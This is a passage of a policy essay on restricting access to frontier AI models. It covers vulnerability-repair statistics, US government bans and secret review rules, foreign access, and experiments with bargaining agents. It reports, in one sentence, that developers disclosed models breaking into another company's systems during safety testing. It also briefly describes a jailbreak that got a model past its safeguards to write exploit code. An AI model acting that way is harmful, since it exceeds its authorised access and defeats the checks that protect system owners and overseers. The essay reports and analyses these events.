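Toh and Jain extend the principle beyond cybersecurity. They would assign each AI system to an access tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its intended use and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. A model with middling test scores that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore be placed in the top tier, open only to vetted organisations and purposes. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's approach in June. It would have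 kept Fable 5 from the public, even with classifiers, because the model was at the frontier. Millions of users would have been denied a better model for ordinary work to control a risk that arises in a small share of requests.

A head start also has to be long enough, because repairing most of the flaws in a program can leave it nearly as easy to break into as before. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker who later gets an equally good model has an independent 10% chance of finding each. With no repairs, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If defenders repair 80 flaws first, the chance is still 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), and if they repair 95, it is 41%. Real flaws differ in seriousness, and an attacker often needs more than one, so repairing the worst first works better than this example implies.

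### How a repair reaches people without the model

The Firefox browser is an example of restricted access protecting outsiders. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. That was more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox normally updates itself, so a user in Lagos who has never heard of Mythos gets the repairs by restarting the browser. People who rely on large online services benefit in the same way. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and its customers benefit from each fix without having to do anything.

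Repairs to software inside other products take longer to arrive. wolfSSL is open-source encryption software used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that could have let a criminal pass off a fake banking site as genuine, and the maintainers repaired it. But a three-year-old router that uses wolfSSL keeps the flawed version until the manufacturer includes the new one in an update and the owner installs it. The flaw will remain if the manufacturer has closed down or stopped supporting that router.

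Organisations that run their own systems face similar delays. A hospital's technical staff have to hear about a repair, test that it won't break other equipment and find a time to install it. Anthropic acknowledges that repairing a newly discovered flaw and getting the repair to users often takes a long time, and that models like Mythos make this wait more dangerous by making flaws quicker and cheaper to exploit. Publishing a repair also alerts attackers to the flaw in older versions, so a hospital that takes six months to install an update may be in more danger after the repair appears than before.

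This process doesn't help with software that an organisation wrote for itself. If a regional hospital built its own appointment system, no Glasswing member has a reason to examine it. The hospital can scan it with a public model or, since 21 August, with Mythos 5 if it buys Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers could scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, which gives them a list of flaws and suggested repairs but doesn't let them give the model other instructions. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on similar terms. The hospital still needs someone to review each repair.

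Anthropic has funded some organisations that would otherwise struggle. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and announced a $35 million fund in August, paid in credits, to help secure open-source software. StateScoop reported a further $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. Local governments elsewhere cannot use that programme. Credits also pay only for the model's work, and organisations often lack the people to check and install what it produces.

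### More reports than repairs

Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for reports and repairs in May, and Anthropic (2026) has updated them since.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
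| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that have been repaired has doubled, but the number still waiting has tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and repaired about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the head start looks much too short to repair everything in open-source software.

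Maintainers appear to repair the worst flaws first. By late May they had repaired 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only about 2% of the rest. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Some maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed and asked it to send reports more slowly.

Independent security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without such a review, some at the maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. It removed duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so the growth in reports is somewhat understated. The repair count may overstate how well users are protected, because a flaw counts as repaired once the maintainer has issued a fix, whether or not users have installed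 it. The dashboard also leaves out the members' own products. Members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but Anthropic didn't say how many had been repaired.

Companies that use a model on their own code seem to repair flaws faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security repaired more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If so, paying more people to repair open-source software could do more to protect outsiders than giving another hundred firms access to Mythos.

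In June, Garrity criticised Anthropic's disclosure record in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline, and several flaws seemed to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them. In a similar case, the security startup AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The overlap still matters, because if other people can find the same flaws without Mythos, attackers may be able to as well.

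### How much depended on the restricted model?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), which Epoch considered a clear and large improvement.

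The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought up to $100 million in credits, so the members may have found more because they searched more. AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

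Epoch's review supports restricting Mythos, because the public mainly lacks the ability to exploit flaws, which is more useful to attackers than to defenders. A firm outside Glasswing can search its own code with a public model and find much of what Mythos would, but it will need more staff time to sort real flaws from false ones, which is hardest for small organisations. The review also weakens Glasswing's results as evidence for restriction, because the members might have found many of the same flaws with the same money and a public model.

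Nobody can observe the attacks that would have followed a general release of Mythos Preview in April. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about them. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and did not cause a catastrophe when it came out. But Epoch found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to tell the two models apart. The version that Glasswing members received was considerably better at exploiting flaws. Epoch expected that if the model were widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

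### Companies as gatekeepers

Even if there is a good case for restricting a model, its developer is not necessarily the right organisation to control access. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, because their decisions now affect which security companies can offer the best protection. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while competitors outside the programme had to ask for it. A company that sells access also has commercial reasons to choose some customers over others. When Anthropic keeps members' names private, outsiders cannot tell whether it has left out a comparable organisation.

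Restricting a model also makes it harder to check the developer's reasons. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos Preview, and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Epoch drew on these results. They answer the suspicion that Anthropic invented the danger, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

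In Anthropic's defence, any choice it made in April would have been a private decision with large effects on other people, even releasing Mythos Preview to everyone or keeping it for its own staff. No public body had the job of choosing defenders. Anthropic has since let far more people apply and published what it expects of them. It has also suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. Toh and Jain would go further and have national AI safety institutes or a standards body set the tiers, using evidence from developers. They accept that rules set in law can be slow and coarse, which is a serious drawback if defenders' advantage over attackers may last only months.

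Competition between developers gives rejected applicants some protection. A contractor that mainly serves the police might fail Anthropic's review and pass OpenAI's. But competition doesn't help an organisation that neither company can verify, or one that operates in a country neither serves.

The published criteria make refusals less arbitrary, since applicants can see what evidence they need and reapply after seven days. Anthropic still judges that evidence, and it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews top-tier applicants together with the US government, so a foreign company that wants to use Mythos for high-risk tests of its own country's power grid must satisfy both.

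## What happens when a government decides who may use a model?

Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose who could use their restricted models, but in June 2026 the US government began to intervene. By early August officials had barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and written review rules that they refused to publish. A government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, and it knows things about threats that companies do not. But US officials have so far acted on secret criteria and doubtful legal authority, and foreigners, who cannot vote in US elections, have the least protection against their decisions.

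### The June order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to PBS, he had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government and other important computer systems.

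Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure this with a classified benchmark, so the public cannot see where the threshold lies. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It may also work with officials to choose which partners get early access.

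Trump's order makes all of this voluntary, and section 3 cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also gives no one a right to enforce against the government in court, so a security company that officials left off the list of trusted partners could not rely on the order to challenge them.

The order could also widen access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. When Anthropic first chose members for Project Glasswing, it favoured large suppliers over organisations like these. However, the order came with no new money for them.

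### The ban on foreign users

Ten days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

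The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

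If these results are right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the ban kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can repeat the comparison on publicly available models. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious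 jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, while Glasswing's foreign members waited for further talks.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

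OpenAI has reportedly described the arrangement differently in private than in public. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, a TechSpot article that relied on a report in The Information, says chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Case-by-case approval gives officials a veto they wouldn't have if the company only told them who its customers were.

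OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the wider release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government.

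The preview lasted 13 days. If officials had first used the full 30 days that the June order allows, the public would have waited about six weeks for a model that the company was ready to release.

### Voluntary on paper

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to help government and companies find and fix software flaws together. Its effect on access is disputed. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. The report predicted that future partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit approval. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases, and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

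The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treats the change as already made, but it relies on the same anonymous sources and so adds little evidence. The companies' later rules suggest a more limited role for the government. When Anthropic opened its verification programme to many more applicants in October, it required a joint review with the government only for the highest tier.

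| Decision | What the June order provides | What companies and reporters described |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a new model to officials | The developer may do so, for up to 30 days before partners get it | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials; Anthropic promised expanded early access |
| Choosing the first users | The developer may choose them together with officials | OpenAI shared its partners' participation; anonymous sources described government approval |
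| Releasing a model to the public | No mandatory licence or permit | OpenAI waited for a green light |
| Withdrawing a released model | No provision | The Commerce Department used export controls, and Anthropic complied |

Only the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was legally required. OpenAI could in principle have refused the White House's request, but it had just seen the government force a rival to switch off its two best products. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, since it was already working with officials. Even so, a company that knows the government can block a model after launch has a strong reason to ask permission first, whatever the order says about licences.

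### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review process. The White House said on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but would not describe the resulting framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day its staff went through the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

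Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account of the framework, based on people briefed about those meetings. They described a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but said the framework did not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of government would take part. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could qualify.

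The framework excludes open models. A company could avoid the review by letting everyone download its model, even though only this form of release is irreversible. The exemption spares small developers and researchers a burdensome process, but it fits poorly with the argument that a model's capabilities make review necessary.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called in September for publication of the White House's framework for testing AI models. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

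At the end of that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The commitment did not settle who may see the review rules, which were still secret on 13 October. On that date Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unknowns including which models the rules cover and whether they prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is unclear whether the White House has published the rules since.

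### Reasons for the government to decide

If a model could help someone attack a power grid, people can reasonably want elected officials, rather than the company selling it, to decide who may use it. Even those who objected most to the events of June accept part of this argument. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets up a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

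Officials also have information that companies lack. A developer can measure how well its model breaks into a certain kind of industrial controller, for example, but may not know that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack those controllers. TechSpot reported that the administration wanted a staggered release of GPT-5.6 so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model.

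However, the same agencies may have reasons to delay defenders. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in an essay that the NSA may know of software flaws it has kept secret for its own use. If so, it would want to learn which of those flaws a new model could find before the software's owners fixed them. A review meant to help defenders could therefore leave them vulnerable for longer. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but if the process were classified, there might not be any even if it had.

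The companies' own safety records strengthen the case for outside control. Nolan (2026) reported that in August Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Government approval of customers would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing. The secure storage and access logs in the August framework are more relevant, but they apply only during the government's review, and only if the developer takes part.

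A public authority also needs a way to tell when a model has become dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government benchmark is the order's most useful contribution because a future mandatory system could be built around it. On that reading, the voluntary framework is an unfinished form of regulation.

### Licensing without a licensing law

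Critics from different political camps have described the result in nearly the same words. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export ban acts as an implicit threat behind every later request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also calls the process involuntary licensing. It mainly objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to pass.

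The legal basis of the June ban was weak in several places, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The Commerce Department used a confidential notice telling one company that it needed a licence to export a particular item. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

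A harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is probably that a chatbot's answers make distillation possible, in which someone trains a new model on those answers and so extracts some of the original model's abilities. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs. The rule still does not treat releasing that version to a foreigner inside the country as an export. If the possibility of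 reconstruction does not make releasing software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the ban. The government lifted the ban a week later, so it still has not had to show that it could lawfully impose another.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers might train their models to score well on them. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and a way to appeal. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners are or the reasons for any decision. Anthropic now publishes more about how it admits applicants to its programmes than the government does about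 how it reviews Anthropic's models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, that officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews.

### Favouring insiders and punishing enemies

Companies that attended the August meeting can prepare for a review that others know only from news reports. Semafor noted that uninvited companies could struggle to decide whether to opt in. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models on the same day, but only one has read the rules. That developer already has a secure facility, suitable logs and a contact in each agency. Its rival has to work out whether its model is covered and then build the facility, which might take several months before its 30 days begin.

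This advantage applies mainly to companies close to the frontier. People briefed on the framework expected it to leave out many developers with less advanced systems, and developers of open models are exempt. Companies left out have neither the burden of the review nor its benefits. The choice of trusted partners may cause more distortion, since it can favour some security firms over others, just as the developers' own choices could.

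The Center for American Progress also warns about political favouritism. It suggests that an administration operating under secret rules could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. It presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that any administration has done it.

There is more evidence for the concern about retaliation. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, which rested on a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's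 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Neither ruling concerned the export ban, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that this history made it hard to tell whether officials had acted on safety concerns or on dislike of the company.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Officials could still act within hours in an emergency, but they would have to defend the decision afterwards. The proposal answers most of the objections from inside the United States. It would do less for a hospital in Spain or a software firm in Kenya, because neither is represented in Congress.

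### Will frontier models become scarce abroad?

Before the government had blocked any model, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that foreigners would lose easy access. Writing after the launches of Glasswing and Daybreak, Leicht expected security concerns, scarce computing power and US policy to reinforce one another. A new model would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to carefully vetted firms. Most other people would eventually use it through restricted products, and would get unrestricted access only after a newer generation had begun going through the same stages.

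Security concerns have made access selective, mainly for cybersecurity work. Foreign customers can buy Fable 5, and its safeguards interfere with only a small share of requests. In cybersecurity, events closely followed Leicht's forecast, including the fixed scanning product through which Enterprise customers use Mythos 5. Leicht also expected fear of distillation to bring stricter checks on customers. Anthropic already diverts suspected distillation attempts, but this is much narrower than the general vetting he described.

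The argument about computing power is that another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, whereas every answer from a language model uses expensive chips. Developers with too few chips therefore have to choose between customers, so a foreign country's large market gives it less bargaining power than it did with older software. Leicht added that efficiency improvements make existing capabilities cheaper but not the most advanced ones, so a second Mythos would not cost less than the first.

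On price, that prediction has been wrong so far. Mythos 5 cost less per token than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs even less. A job may still cost more if the newer model uses more tokens, and a company can also sell below cost. There are still signs of scarcity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). So far, scarcity has meant high costs for Anthropic and limits on usage, but there is no sign that developers are turning away foreign customers to serve Americans.

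The strongest evidence for Leicht's forecast comes from US policy. Within weeks of the essay, the government had barred every foreign national from two models and approved only US organisations to use Mythos 5 when it first returned. But both restrictions were short, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in under two weeks rather than the months Leicht had imagined. Leicht also expected the United States eventually to use access as leverage in trade or diplomatic disputes, as it has with intelligence, but no such case has come to light.

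Competition from China may limit how long the United States can delay foreign access to its models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that US restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, responded that burdensome American rules were a way to "lose the AI race". But Leicht argued in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

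### Trading electricity for access

Leicht's main recommendation is that US allies host American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. A country would offer cheap energy, and the company would agree by contract to always supply its best models there. If the company broke the contract, it would lose its power supply and could not use an expensive building. If the US government ordered the company to cut off access, the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the order.

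A hypothetical data centre that draws 500 megawatts around the clock would use about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the host country about $88 million annually. If the building and its chips cost $15 billion, the country could threaten to shut down an asset worth about 170 times its yearly payment. But investors would want a much larger discount before accepting a contract that let a foreign government switch off their property. Leicht acknowledges that the incentive would have to match this risk.

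The June ban applied to foreigners wherever they were and took effect immediately, so a data centre in Norway would not have helped a Norwegian user that evening. No contract could have allowed Anthropic to ignore a binding US order. Norway could have cut the power, but this would have punished the company for its government's decision and stopped any other services in the same building. The arrangement is better at deterring a ban than at guaranteeing access, and it deters only if American technology companies can change their government's mind.

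Hosting data centres is also an option for only some countries. A country with spare hydroelectric power or gas has energy to sell, but Malawi, where many people have no electricity, does not. Host countries would also need to protect the sites well, since Leicht expects developers to keep their weights out of data centres where spies could steal them.

### Building a model or preparing to switch

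A country that trains its own model does not need an American company's permission to use it. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build frontier systems today, but thinks they should keep some ability to build models for emergencies. The Paris company Mistral released a model with a trillion weights in October, so Europe can train very large models, though size alone does not put a model at the frontier.

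A weaker national model would be enough for many purposes during a cut-off, such as translating official letters or helping a tax office answer routine questions. It would be much less useful to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the latest foreign model. National models also depend on imported chips, which have their own export rules. A Biden administration rule included country-by-country limits on chip exports, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A later president could bring such limits back.

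A cheaper precaution is to prepare to switch suppliers. A hospital group that uses Fable 5 to summarise patient records could test another model on the same task every few months, and keep its instructions and data in a form that both models can use. It would then know how much accuracy it would lose by switching, and which summaries staff would have to check more carefully. In June, even a customer with no second supplier could have moved to Opus 4.8, because the ban did not cover Anthropic's older models.

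Having a second American supplier protects a foreign customer against an order aimed at one company, but not against a general US policy. On 26 June, for example, a customer in Germany could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Leicht considers Chinese models an attractive backup for some applications, especially open models, which neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw once they have been downloaded. Hosted Chinese models carry a similar risk of interruption, because Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI in October.

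The research company Gartner called the June ban the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last. Organisations tend to discover what depends on a model only when they lose access to it, so turning it off for a day beforehand is a useful test.

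## How much do people gain from having a better model than others?

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could still use an older Claude model, so their loss depended on how much more they could do with the newer one. Experiments suggest that having any model at all makes a large difference to many kinds of office work. Having a stronger model than someone else makes a smaller difference, which is clearest when the model acts alone, for example by bargaining over a price. Researchers know much less about how much of the advantage remains once everyone has the same model.

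### A flea market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025 to buy and sell their belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they would accept. Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

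Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. The volunteers didn't know how the markets differed or which one would lead to real exchanges. The real exchanges came from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

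Each person was randomly assigned a model, so the differences below are probably due to the models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
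| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so the advantage in selling was worth 22% of the median price or 13% of the mean. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high because the agents chose whom to deal with. Some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keen buyers rather than from haggling.

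Most of the Opus users' extra deals may be ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The real market, in which all agents were Opus, had 186 of the four markets' 782 deals, so the other three averaged 199. If stronger agents created many trades that would not otherwise have happened, the all-Opus market should have had more deals than the mixed ones. A single market is weak evidence, though.

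Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people instruct their agents affects the results.

### Losses that people do not notice

The volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic showed the volunteers their results from all four markets before they answered. A real customer would see only their own agent's deal, so they would have even less chance of noticing a bad one.

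The volunteers also ranked the four bundles of goods they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.345), but the group was too small to detect a moderate preference. At least 20 of the 28 would have needed to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. People may also have ranked the bundles by how much they liked the goods. Someone who paid $3 too much for a lamp they loved could prefer that bundle to a cheaper one without the lamp.

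Even so, unnoticed losses would be a serious problem in a real market. Customers who don't know that their agent bargains badly have no reason to complain, switch or pay for a better one, so they go on losing money and the provider loses no business. If nobody can tell good agents from bad ones, providers also have little reason to spend money on quality, much as in the markets that Akerlof described. A person who lost $2.50 on each of 200 purchases a year would lose $500, about twice the yearly cost of a $20 monthly subscription, though no single loss would be large enough to investigate.

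*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists two remedies that supporters of AI agents have proposed: a basic agent service for everyone, and a system of credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials would at least tell people when they were outmatched, but if all the large retailers used strong agents, a person with a weak one would have few places left to shop.

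Project Deal's volunteers were colleagues at an AI company who traded for small sums, and at least one told Claude it was important to seem nice rather than be a haggler. A company whose agent tries to maximise profit might take much more from a weak opponent. But shoppers in ordinary markets can compare prices or refuse an offer, and many goods have fixed prices.

Anthropic also compared its flagship with its smallest model, so the gap between two neighbouring models is probably narrower. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the restricted models of 2026, whose users mostly compete with people who have the best public model.

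### Bargaining over houses and cars

An earlier simulation also found that the side with the weaker model lost money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. To estimate what a weak model costs its user, they took the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed and compared the prices with those reached when DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargained against itself.

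When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, buyers using one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more. When the buyer used DeepSeek-R1, sellers using a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit can be far greater. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $18,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000. A price 9.5% lower, the average loss for sellers with a weaker model, would cost the dealer $1,900 of a $2,000 profit. A buyer who overpaid by 2% on the same car would lose $400.

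Some weak models also agreed to prices above the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did so in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But the cheap GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often (0.4%), so small models don't necessarily overspend more. Several buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then accepted a price above the retail price.

All of these models are now old, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately did little to improve the agents' instructions, so a better prompt might prevent some of the losses.

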